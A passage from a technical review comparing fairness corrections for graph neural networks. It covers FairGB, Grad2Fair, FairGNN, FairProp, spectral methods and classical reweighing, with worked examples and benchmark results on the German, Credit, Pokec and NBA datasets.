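which gives every combination the same total influence. Suppose there were only two combinations, one with 80 people and an average error of 0.2, the other with 20 people and an average error of 0.4. Balancing by numbers would give each person in the smaller combination four times the weight of a person in the larger one. With sums of 16 and 8, FairGB gives them only twice the weight, because their larger errors already increase their influence.

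Li and colleagues tested the two components separately, using a GNN called GraphSAGE. The table gives the parity gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

| Dataset | No correction | Mixing only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28.2 (71.8%) | 7.1 (71.8%) | 4.1 (70.4%) | 2.2 (70.8%) |
| Bail | 3.8 (88.6%) | 1.4 (94.0%) | 1.3 (87.2%) | 0.8 (92.6%) |
| Credit | 15.9 (75.8%) | 6.8 (74.5%) | 5.8 (78.2%) | 3.3 (79.4%) |

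The weights alone closed the gaps at least as well as mixing did. Mixing mainly helped accuracy on Bail, where only 100 people had labels and the weights may have caused overfitting. The full method's gap on Credit is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 1.6 instead of 3.3.

FairGB needs sensitive attributes only for labelled people and adds just one setting for developers to choose. But all three test datasets link people with similar records, so the tests do not show how well FairGB works when the links are real friendships.

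### Upweighting errors without knowing anyone's group

FairGB and reweighing both require data on each person's group. Grad2Fair (Zhu et al., 2026) does not. In the original example, reweighing gives weights above 1 to hired women and the rejected man, the applicants who don't fit the pattern of past decisions. A model that relies on this pattern will tend to misclassify them, so its errors may reveal some of them.

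Grad2Fair first trains a model to be more biased. After a normal start, the model learns only from the examples about which it is most confident, which should strengthen its reliance on simple patterns. Grad2Fair then finds the people whom this model misclassifies. For each person $u$, it computes $k_u$, the size of the gradient of the person's loss with respect to their own features. It rescales these values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and trains a new model with the weights

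$$w_u=\begin{cases}1+\lambda\,\tilde k_u & \text{if the first model misclassifies } u,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tilde k_u$ is the rescaled value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If three misclassified people have gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and $\lambda$ is 10, their weights are 1, 6 and 11.

FairGB gives less weight to a group whose gradients are already large, whereas Grad2Fair gives more weight to misclassified people with large gradients.

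Zhu and colleagues prove that the weights reduce the difference in loss between people who fit the dominant pattern and people who don't. The proof assumes that the weighted training steps favour the people who don't fit, which is most of what has to be proved. The result also doesn't directly concern the parity gap, because the people who don't fit the pattern can include members of both groups, like the hired women and the rejected man.

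The number of contacts can also distort the weights. In a linear GCN with one layer, the score of person $u$ includes $u$'s own features with a share of $a_{uu}=1/(d_u+1)$, where $d_u$ is the number of contacts. The size of the gradient is therefore

$$k_u=\frac{|p_u-y_u|}{d_u+1}\,\|\theta\| .$$

For a misclassified person, $|p_u-y_u|$ is between 0.5 and 1, so the error can change $k_u$ by a factor of two at most. But for the same error, $k_u$ is 9.5 times as large for someone with one contact as for someone with 18. The weights may therefore depend more on how few contacts people have than on how wrong the model's predictions for them are. The GCN in the experiments was close to this case, with one layer followed by a linear classifier.

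On Credit, Grad2Fair reduced a GCN's parity gap from 11.9 to 4.7, although the standard deviation over five runs was 4.6. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.2%. Both results are for a version without the first stage, which was fairer on those datasets. Restricting the gradient-based weights to misclassified people seems to matter more than the first stage. When Zhu and colleagues applied them to everyone, fairness did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

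A developer without data on sensitive attributes also can't measure the parity gap, so they can't tell whether a given $\lambda$ helps. Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients. On three sets of artificial graphs, this distance correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias they had built in. However, the two groups' gradients overlapped completely on Pokec-z, so there would be little distance to measure there.

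### An estimator, an adversary and a covariance penalty

FairGNN, a method from 2021, needs the sensitive attributes of only a few people and estimates the rest. Dai and Wang note that people are often unwilling to disclose them, and cite a finding that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their full profiles public. In their Pokec experiments, they assumed that 200 users had disclosed their region.

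FairGNN trains three networks together. The first is the GNN that predicts the labels. The second, the estimator, is a GCN that predicts the missing sensitive attributes. This works because of homophily: the regions of a few users reveal a good deal about their friends' regions. The third, the adversary, tries to recover the known or estimated attribute $\hat s$ from the first network's representations. The objective is

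$$\min_{\text{GNN, estimator}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ L_C+L_E+\alpha\,|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat s,\hat y)|-\beta L_A .$$

$L_C$ is the loss on the labels, $L_E$ is the estimator's loss on the known attributes, $L_A$ is the adversary's prediction error, and $\hat y$ is the predicted probability of a positive label. The adversary is trained to minimize $L_A$, while the GNN is trained to increase it by removing information about the attribute. Adversarial training can be unstable, so Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty from Zafar and colleagues as a second safeguard. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two corrections.

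Their main theorem shows that the estimates don't have to be accurate. Suppose that the adversarial training reaches its optimum, so the representations $h$ have the same distribution in both estimated groups. Each estimated group is a mixture of the true groups. If a share $a$ of the people with $\hat s=1$ truly have $s=1$, and a share $b$ of those with $\hat s=0$ do, then

$$a\,P(h\mid s=1)+(1-a)\,P(h\mid s=0)=b\,P(h\mid s=1)+(1-b)\,P(h\mid s=0).$$

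Rearranging gives $(a-b)\,[P(h\mid s=1)-P(h\mid s=0)]=0$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, the distributions must also be equal in the true groups, and statistical parity follows.

The theorem therefore has two conditions. First, the estimates must be better or worse than random, so that $a\ne b$, which is easy to satisfy. Second, among people with the same true attribute, the estimate must be independent of the representation. Otherwise, the two mixtures in the equation might not contain the same distributions. Dai and Wang consider the second condition generally true because the two networks share no parameters.

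This is doubtful, because both networks use the same features and the same friendships. The estimator will tend to get the region wrong for people whose friends live mostly in the other region, and the GNN computes these people's representations from the same friends. The following example shows what could go wrong:

| True region | Estimated region | People | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
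| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The model approves 20 of 50 people in each estimated region, so neither the covariance nor an adversary that saw only these decisions would reveal a problem. But it approves 60% of the people who actually live in region 1 and 20% of those who live in region 0. The example is extreme, but only one of the theorem's two conditions, independence, rules it out.

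In tests on Pokec-z, Dai and Wang removed one component of FairGNN at a time. Without the estimator, the parity gap was much larger, because 200 people were too few. Replacing the GCN estimator with an MLP lowered the estimator's AUC from 0.80 to 0.69 but widened the gap only slightly, which is consistent with the theorem. Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty also widened the gap considerably, so the penalty taken from Zafar and colleagues does help reduce it.

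The full FairGNN method reduced a GCN's parity gap on Pokec-z from 9.9 to 0.9, while accuracy barely fell (70.2% to 70.0%). Lin and colleagues later got a much weaker result for FairGNN on the same dataset, with a gap of 4.3 and an accuracy of 65.7%. Networks trained against each other can be hard to tune, which may explain part of the difference.

Several later methods, including Fairwos and Themis, also predict the missing attributes and then apply a fairness constraint. Zhu and colleagues argue that wrong predictions can make such a constraint useless or harmful, so Grad2Fair does not rely on such predictions.

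### Equalising the groups after every round

FairProp, from October 2026, changes message passing itself. It builds on APPNP, a GNN that works in two stages. An MLP first turns each person's own features into a list of numbers, and message passing then smooths these lists over the graph. FairProp adds a correction after each round:

$$H^{(t+1)}=P\big[(1-\gamma)\,S\,H^{(t)}+\gamma\,H^{(0)}\big].$$

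$H^{(0)}$ contains the MLP's lists, $S$ combines each person's list with those of their contacts, and $\gamma$ is the share of the original list that each round mixes back in. The operation $P$ subtracts the average of each person's group from their list and adds the overall average.

To illustrate $P$, suppose that among the four friends from the first example, Ana and Ben belong to one group and Cleo and Dev to another. After one round of plain averaging, the group averages are 28.75 and 40, and the overall average is about 34.4. FairProp would raise the first group's numbers by 5.6 and lower the second group's by the same amount.

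| Applicant | Group | After averaging | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Ben | 1 | 35 | 40.6 |
| Cleo | 2 | 35 | 29.4 |
| Dev | 2 | 45 | 39.4 |

Both groups now have the same average, so $\theta^{\top}(\bar h_1-\bar h_0)=0$ for any weights $\theta$, where $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ are the groups' average representations. Any linear final layer therefore satisfies the covariance constraint with $c=0$. FairProp also shares the constraint's main weakness. A lender that approved everyone above 40 would approve only Dev before the correction and only Ben after it, leaving an approval gap of 50 points in both cases.

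With FairProp, a lender would have to know and use each applicant's group when making a decision, which reweighing and the covariance constraint were meant to avoid. Ben and Cleo had the same number before the correction, and their numbers now differ only because they belong to different groups. If FairProp made the correction only once, after the last round, a linear final layer would in effect apply a separate cut-off to each group.

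Kariotakis and Konar correct after every round instead, so that later rounds can spread the adjustment through the network. They prove that the rounds converge to the representation that best balances smoothness over the graph with closeness to the MLP's output, among all those with equal group averages. This optimisation problem is convex, unlike the one in FMP, an earlier method that also built fairness into message passing. Training the MLP is still non-convex.

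| Dataset | APPNP accuracy | FairProp accuracy | APPNP parity gap | FairProp parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The remaining 3.5-point gap on Recidivism shows that equal averages do not always produce equal decisions. APPNP also did poorly on this dataset, where the GCN tested by Qian and colleagues reached 84.5% accuracy. When Kariotakis and Konar predicted numbers instead of labels, a linear final layer made the groups' average predictions exactly equal. This barely increased the average error on Pokec, but raised it from 0.404 to 0.481 on German.

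Kariotakis and Konar offer two ways to adjust the correction. One allows a small difference between the group averages, which recovers some of the lost accuracy on the German dataset. The other adds a penalty that reduces the spread within each group. In link prediction tests, a strong penalty eliminated the remaining gap only by making everyone's representation nearly identical, so the model could no longer predict links.

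### Making group differences fade faster

Differences between weakly connected groups fade slowly during message passing, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues try to make them fade faster. In the simplest version of their heat model, each round replaces the numbers $x$ with $x-Lx$, where $L$ is the Laplacian matrix. $Lx$ measures how each person's number differs from those of their contacts, so subtracting it brings neighbours' numbers closer together.

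Their first method, Fair Vector Projection, adds a term that acts directly on the difference between the groups:

$$x\ \to\ x-Lx-\gamma\,\langle z,x\rangle\,z .$$

The vector $z$ has positive entries for one group and negative entries for the other, scaled so that $\langle z,x\rangle$ is proportional to the difference between the group averages. In the simple case where 95% of a person's contacts are from their own group, 90% of the difference remains after each round of averaging, and 59% after five rounds. With $\gamma=0.5$, 40% remains after each round and about 1% after five. If $\gamma$ is above 1.9, the difference grows and changes sign in every round.

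Fair Vector Projection is close to FairProp, since for two groups both methods correct along the same vector $z$. FairProp removes the whole difference present at the end of a round, whereas Fair Vector Projection subtracts a chosen share of the difference present at the start.

The other two methods change how quickly patterns in the network fade. Any set of values on a graph's nodes is a sum of patterns that fade at different rates, and the slowest ones typically separate large communities. Fair Spectral Projection computes the slowest patterns, selects those that correlate with the sensitive attribute, and makes them fade faster. Fair Spectral Filter raises the fading rates with a smooth curve that peaks at the rates of the selected patterns, so it also speeds up unrelated patterns with similar rates. Both methods can remove useful information if the communities these patterns separate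 also differ in their true labels.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues prove that all three methods eventually remove the group difference, and that the deviation from the uncorrected model is at most proportional to $\gamma$. They measure the difference in continuous values such as probabilities, so a gap in decisions can remain. The corrections take little computing time, but finding the slow patterns requires a separate calculation beforehand.

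The three methods were tested in a GNN that learns a small matrix for each link, and the results were averaged over several datasets. When the matrices were diagonal, the uncorrected model had a parity gap of 11.4, which the methods reduced to between 5.1 and 7.4. Accuracy rose from 58% to between 67% and 70%. With unrestricted matrices, however, Fair Vector Projection increased the gap from 10.4 to 17.1. Most of these figures have large standard deviations, up to 21.6 points for a parity gap, so the rankings are uncertain.

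The methods need everyone's sensitive attribute to construct $z$. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues consider this a weakness and suggest replacing unknown attributes with probabilities from a classifier. If that classifier also used the graph, its errors could depend on the same friendships that the representations depend on, as in FairGNN.

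## Tests of classical methods against graph-specific ones

A developer with linked data can ignore the links and apply a fairness correction to an ordinary tabular model, train a GNN with a simple correction, or use a method designed for graphs. Three studies compare some of these options. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test different classical methods and only two include links between people who know each other.

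### Table methods with network positions added

When Dai and Wang introduced FairGNN, they compared it with two adversarial methods for tabular data, Debias and ALFR. Debias trains a classifier together with an adversary that tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the predicted probabilities. ALFR removes information about the attribute from the features and then trains a linear classifier on what remains. Dai and Wang also tested a version of each method that used DeepWalk's summary of a person's network position as extra features.

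The next table gives accuracy, followed by the parity gap in percentage points. FairGCN is FairGNN built on a GCN.

| Model | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.3%, 3.8 | 63.1%, 3.3 | 63.6%, 6.0 |
| Debias | 65.2%, 1.9 | 62.6%, 2.4 | 63.1%, 2.5 |
| MLP with network positions | 68.6%, 6.9 | 66.3%, 8.7 | 66.1%, 10.9 |
| Debias with network positions | 67.5%, 4.7 | 65.6%, 3.6 | 65.6%, 5.3 |
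| GCN | 70.2%, 9.9 | 70.5%, 9.6 | 71.2%, 7.9 |
| FairGCN | 70.0%, 0.9 | 70.1%, 0.8 | 71.1%, 1.0 |

Adding network positions made Debias and ALFR more accurate but less fair on all three datasets. On Pokec-z, ALFR's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.0%, and its fairness gap grew from 2.8 to 5.8. FairGCN was more accurate and fairer than any version of these tabular methods, and Dai and Wang conclude that GNNs need their own fairness methods.

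The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion. Debias was at most 1.1 points less accurate than the MLP with the same inputs, so the correction reduced accuracy only slightly. It trailed FairGCN mainly because its base model was weaker. A better test would have applied the same correction to a GCN.

FairGCN comes close to testing classical methods against graph-specific ones. Its adversary and covariance penalty both derive from methods for tabular data, and Dai and Wang added them to a GCN. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using classical tools inside a GNN than for abandoning them.

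With network positions, Debias removed 32% of the MLP's gap on Pokec-z, 59% on Pokec-n and 51% on NBA, whereas FairGCN removed about 90% of the GCN's gap on each dataset. But FairGCN had more information about the sensitive attribute. On Pokec, Debias had to learn from the 200 users whose region was known, while FairGCN could also use its estimates of everyone else's region. Dai and Wang did not test Debias with those estimates.

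FairGNN has also done less well when others tested it. Qian and colleagues ran it with their common selection rule. On Pokec-z, it reached an accuracy of 66.0% with a gap of 2.4, close to the 65.2% and 2.8 of an MLP with no correction. On Pokec-n, FairGNN had 65.7% and 5.8, and the MLP 67.4% and 6.6. In these tests, a developer who ignored the Pokec friendships and used the MLP would have lost almost nothing compared with one who used FairGNN. FairGNN clearly beat the MLP on both measures only on NBA (70.3% and 1.9, against 67.3% and 4.0), and there its equal opportunity gap was larger.

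Dai and Wang did not compare their method with reweighing or the original covariance constraint, so their results do not directly show how a reweighed GCN would have performed.

### Two formulas for the weights

Li and colleagues did put simple weights on a GNN, but not the weights that Kamiran and Calders proposed. With $N$ training examples, of which $n_{ys}$ have label $y$ and sensitive attribute $s$, they use group-balanced weighting:

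$$w_{ys}=\frac{N}{n_{ys}}.$$

The average weighted loss is then

$$\frac1N\sum_i \frac{N}{n_{y_is_i}}\,\ell_i=\sum_{y,s}\Big(\frac1{n_{ys}}\sum_{i\in(y,s)}\ell_i\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss for person $i$. The model minimises the sum of four averages, one for each combination of label and attribute, and a combination with 20 people counts as much as one with 700.

In the same notation, Kamiran and Calders's weight is $n_s n_y/(N n_{ys})$, where $n_s$ and $n_y$ are the sizes of the group and the label class. Group-balanced weighting multiplies this by $N^2/(n_s n_y)$, which gives more weight to small groups and rare labels even when group and label are unrelated.

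For the ten job applicants, the group-balanced weights are 2.5, 10, 5 and 3.33. Dividing each weight by four makes the applicants' weights sum to ten, as in reweighing, and does not change which model has the lowest loss.

| Applicants | Number | Reweighing: weight (total) | Group-balanced: weight (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 4 | 0.75 (3) | 0.63 (2.5) |
| Rejected men | 1 | 2 (2) | 2.5 (2.5) |
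| Hired women | 2 | 1.5 (3) | 1.25 (2.5) |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.67 (2) | 0.83 (2.5) |

Both formulas make the label independent of sex, but reweighing keeps the company's overall hiring rate at 60%, while group-balanced weighting lowers it to 50%.

That is enough to change decisions in the earlier example, where the model used only the job each person applied for and accepted all board and healthcare applicants after reweighing. With group-balanced weights, the hired healthcare applicants have a total weight of 1.9 and the rejected one has 2.5, so the model rejects everyone in healthcare. It accepts three of the five men and one of the five women, which narrows the parity gap from 60 points to 40. The equal opportunity gap widens from zero to 25 points, because the model accepts three of the four men the company hired but only one of the two women it hired.

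Group-balanced weighting also changes people's weights when the groups already have the same rate of positive labels. Suppose that one group has 900 people, another has 100, and 80% of each have positive labels. Reweighing gives everyone a weight of 1, but group-balanced weighting gives a quarter of the total weight to the 20 people with negative labels in the smaller group. This reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, from 1,000 to about 230.

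Good results for one formula may not hold for the other. The two formulas should behave most alike when the groups are similar in size and the labels are evenly split.

### Group-balanced weighting on a GNN

Li and colleagues trained GraphSAGE with these weights on German, Bail and Credit and repeated each experiment ten times. They also tried oversampling, which copies people from the smaller combinations, along with their links, until all four are the same size. The table again gives accuracy and the parity gap. The last row comes from Qian and colleagues, because Li and colleagues did not test a model without links.

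| Method | German | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, no correction | 71.8%, 28.2 | 88.6%, 3.8 | 75.8%, 15.9 |
| Group-balanced weighting | 70.4%, 4.8 | 87.2%, 0.7 | 75.2%, 4.6 |
| Oversampling | 70.0%, 4.0 | 89.4%, 1.7 | 79.1%, 3.9 |
| FairGNN | 70.6%, 7.7 | 87.7%, 1.9 | 75.3%, 6.2 |
| FairGB | 70.8%, 2.2 | 92.6%, 0.8 | 79.4%, 1.6 |
| MLP, no correction | 71.4%, 7.3 | 88.1%, 0.8 | 76.9%, 2.3 |

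Weighting cut the parity gap by more than two thirds on all three datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On every dataset, its parity gap was smaller than those of four graph-specific methods (FairGNN, EDITS, NIFTY and CAF), and it added no settings to tune. The equal opportunity gap also fell, from 19.4 to 2.2 on German and from 13.5 to 2.8 on Credit. FairGB did even better on German and Credit.

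The lead over FairGNN is less certain than the averages suggest. FairGNN's parity gap had a standard deviation of 8.1 points on German and 5.6 on Credit, so a few unlucky runs could account for the lead there. Bail is the only dataset where the lead is large compared with the variation between runs.

Li and colleagues also rank the ten methods on each of five measures and average the ranks, so a lower score is better. This average is a poor guide to fairness because three of the five measures concern predictive performance. Weighting scored 4.6 and FairGNN 5.5, but GraphSAGE without any correction also scored 5.5, despite a gap of 28 points on the German dataset.

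About 70% of the clients in the German dataset have good credit, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and have no fairness gap. All the corrected models are close to that accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether a correction worked or the model nearly stopped distinguishing between clients.

On tabular data, oversampling and group-balanced weighting should give almost the same model. Oversampling was about 4 points more accurate than weighting on the Credit graph and 2 points more accurate on the Bail graph. The difference may come from the copied people's effect on other people's neighbourhoods, or from details of the training. Copying people did no visible harm, at least on these graphs.

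The main reason for caution is that an MLP with no fairness correction (bottom row of the table) did about as well as the weighted GNN on Bail and better on Credit. The two studies may differ in data splits and other details, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, the artificial links probably created much of the disparity that the weights removed.

Li and colleagues show that simple weights can work on a GNN, which contradicts the claim that graphs make such methods useless. They do not show whether the weights still work when the links are useful.

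### Reweighing without the graph

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested the remaining option, reweighing a model that never sees the links. They presumably used the formula from the original 2009 paper, which they cite for the method. They compared 28 models on five datasets: NBA, the two Pokec networks, German, and Compas, a set of criminal defendants' records with artificial links. For each model, they tried 200 random settings and kept the most accurate one with a parity gap below 20% on validation data.

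Reweighing averaged 70.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 5.2 points, while FairGNN averaged 68.0% with the same gap. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues combine accuracy and parity in a single score, the distance from a model with perfect accuracy and no parity gap. They rank one of their own methods first in the text, but in their table reweighing has a slightly smaller distance (30.52 against 30.68).

The error bars, ±4.5 and ±2.2 for accuracy and about ±5 for both gaps, are the standard deviations of each method's results across the five datasets. They mostly reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets, so their wide overlap doesn't show whether one method is better. Comparing the two methods on each dataset is more useful. Reweighing was more accurate on four of the five and had the smaller gap on three.

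One of FairGNN's two wins on parity was on the German dataset, where its gap was zero because it predicted good credit for every client. Without that dataset, the average gap is 4.2 for reweighing and 6.5 for FairGNN.

Classical methods also differed from one another. An MLP with an adversary had an average gap of 12.6 points, compared with 8.5 for an MLP without one. Dai and Wang had chosen this kind of adversarial correction to represent methods for tabular data, which might have looked better if they had picked reweighing instead.

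### Results on real friendships

The appendix gives separate results for the three networks with real links. XGBoost, one of the table models, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Fair Vector Projection is the version with diagonal matrices.

| Method | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without links* | | | |
| Logistic regression | 66.5%, 8.7 | 67.3%, 6.2 | 65.4%, 9.3 |
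| XGBoost | 70.7%, 6.2 | 71.3%, 1.8 | 67.3%, 6.3 |
| Reweighing | 70.3%, 0.3 | 71.1%, 0.3 | 64.4%, 5.0 |
| *With links* | | | |
| GCN | 69.0%, 9.7 | 67.9%, 2.3 | 61.4%, 0.0 |
| FairGNN | 68.5%, 7.7 | 67.9%, 4.2 | 65.4%, 1.1 |
| Undersampling | 68.3%, 4.9 | 66.5%, 1.0 | 63.4%, 1.1 |
| Fair Vector Projection | 70.0%, 0.4 | 69.2%, 0.8 | 66.3%, 1.7 |

On both Pokec networks, reweighing was fairer and more accurate than FairGNN, even though it did not use the friendship links. Fair Vector Projection was about as good on Pokec-n and slightly less accurate on Pokec-z. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tried nine variants, including Fair Vector Projection, so a strong result for one of them is less surprising than if they had tried only one method.

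On NBA, by contrast, reweighing left a larger gap than the graph-specific methods did. The test set has only about 100 players, about 27 of them in the smaller group, so one changed prediction in that group moves the gap by almost 4 percentage points. The GCN's gap of zero is also meaningless, because the model gave every player the same prediction.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues do not say which classifier they reweighed, and they report two different sets of results for reweighing. In the second set, which is in the appendix, reweighing has an accuracy of only 66.7% on Pokec-n and 66.5% on Pokec-z, with gaps of 3.1 and 0.5. The results for logistic regression, XGBoost and the ordinary MLP are the same in both sets. On Pokec-z, the reweighed model's AUC is 79.4 in the first set, close to XGBoost's 79.1, and 73.6 in the second, close to logistic regression's 72.7. The most likely explanation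 is that they reweighed boosted trees in the first set and logistic regression in the second.

In the second set, FairGNN is more accurate than reweighing on both Pokec networks, by 1.4 and 1.8 points, but its fairness gaps are much larger, at 11.1 and 6.3. Reweighing is therefore still fairer after the change of classifier, but no longer more accurate. Its earlier advantage in accuracy seems to have come from the trees, since XGBoost was just as accurate without the weights.

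This also complicates the usual argument for using the graph, that a GCN is more accurate than an MLP. The GCN was more accurate on both Pokec networks in these tests, but XGBoost was more accurate than either model.

However, the newer data favoured table models. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used reduced versions of Pokec with 6,185 and 7,659 users and trained on half of them, whereas Dai and Wang had 500 labelled users. Each user in the newer data had about 270 features and about five contacts, compared with 59 features and 18 contacts in Dai and Wang's data. Links would probably be more useful in data with few features, few labels and many contacts.

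How much the links can help also depends on how often they connect people with the same label. In the reduced Pokec networks, where the label is field of work, about 59% of links do, compared with about 50% if links formed at random. About 95% of links connect users from the same region, compared with about 54% at random. The friendships thus carry some information about a user's field of work and a great deal about region. In NBA, 51% of links join players with the same label, about what would be expected by chance, although links can be useful in other ways.

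Reweighing was less effective at equalizing error rates than at achieving parity. On all three real networks, it had a larger gap than FairGNN on the measure that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call equal odds, which is related to the equal opportunity gap. The difference was small on Pokec-n (3.0 against 2.2) but larger on Pokec-z (4.8 against 0.4) and NBA (39 against 20). This is consistent with how reweighing works, since it makes the label and sensitive attribute independent, which is closer to statistical parity than to equal error rates. A lender that cares mainly about applicants who would repay could still reasonably prefer FairGNN.

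### Simple corrections on real links

The most direct test of whether reweighing carries over would be to train a GNN with Kamiran and Calders's weights on real friendship data. None of the three studies does this, but two of their results come close.

One such test is the undersampling row in the table above. Undersampling generally drops training examples from the larger groups until the groups are balanced. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues take their version from an earlier benchmark of GNNs and do not describe how it chooses which examples to drop. On Pokec-n, undersampling had half the GCN's parity gap and was 0.7 points less accurate. On Pokec-z, it had less than half the GCN's gap and was 1.4 points less accurate. It also had smaller gaps than FairGNN on both networks.

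If undersampling works this well on real links, reweighing might too, since it can produce the same balance without discarding anyone. But the evidence is thin, because each figure comes from one final run on about 1,500 to 1,900 test users. With a sample that size, a parity gap has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, even without counting variation between training runs, and FairGNN's gaps were only about 3 points larger than undersampling's.

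When Dai and Wang removed the adversary from FairGNN, its covariance penalty, a version of the covariance constraint, still reduced the parity gap on Pokec-z, a strongly segregated friendship network. The penalty used probabilities and mostly estimated regions, so the test does not show how well the original constraint would have worked with the GCN's scores and everyone's true region.
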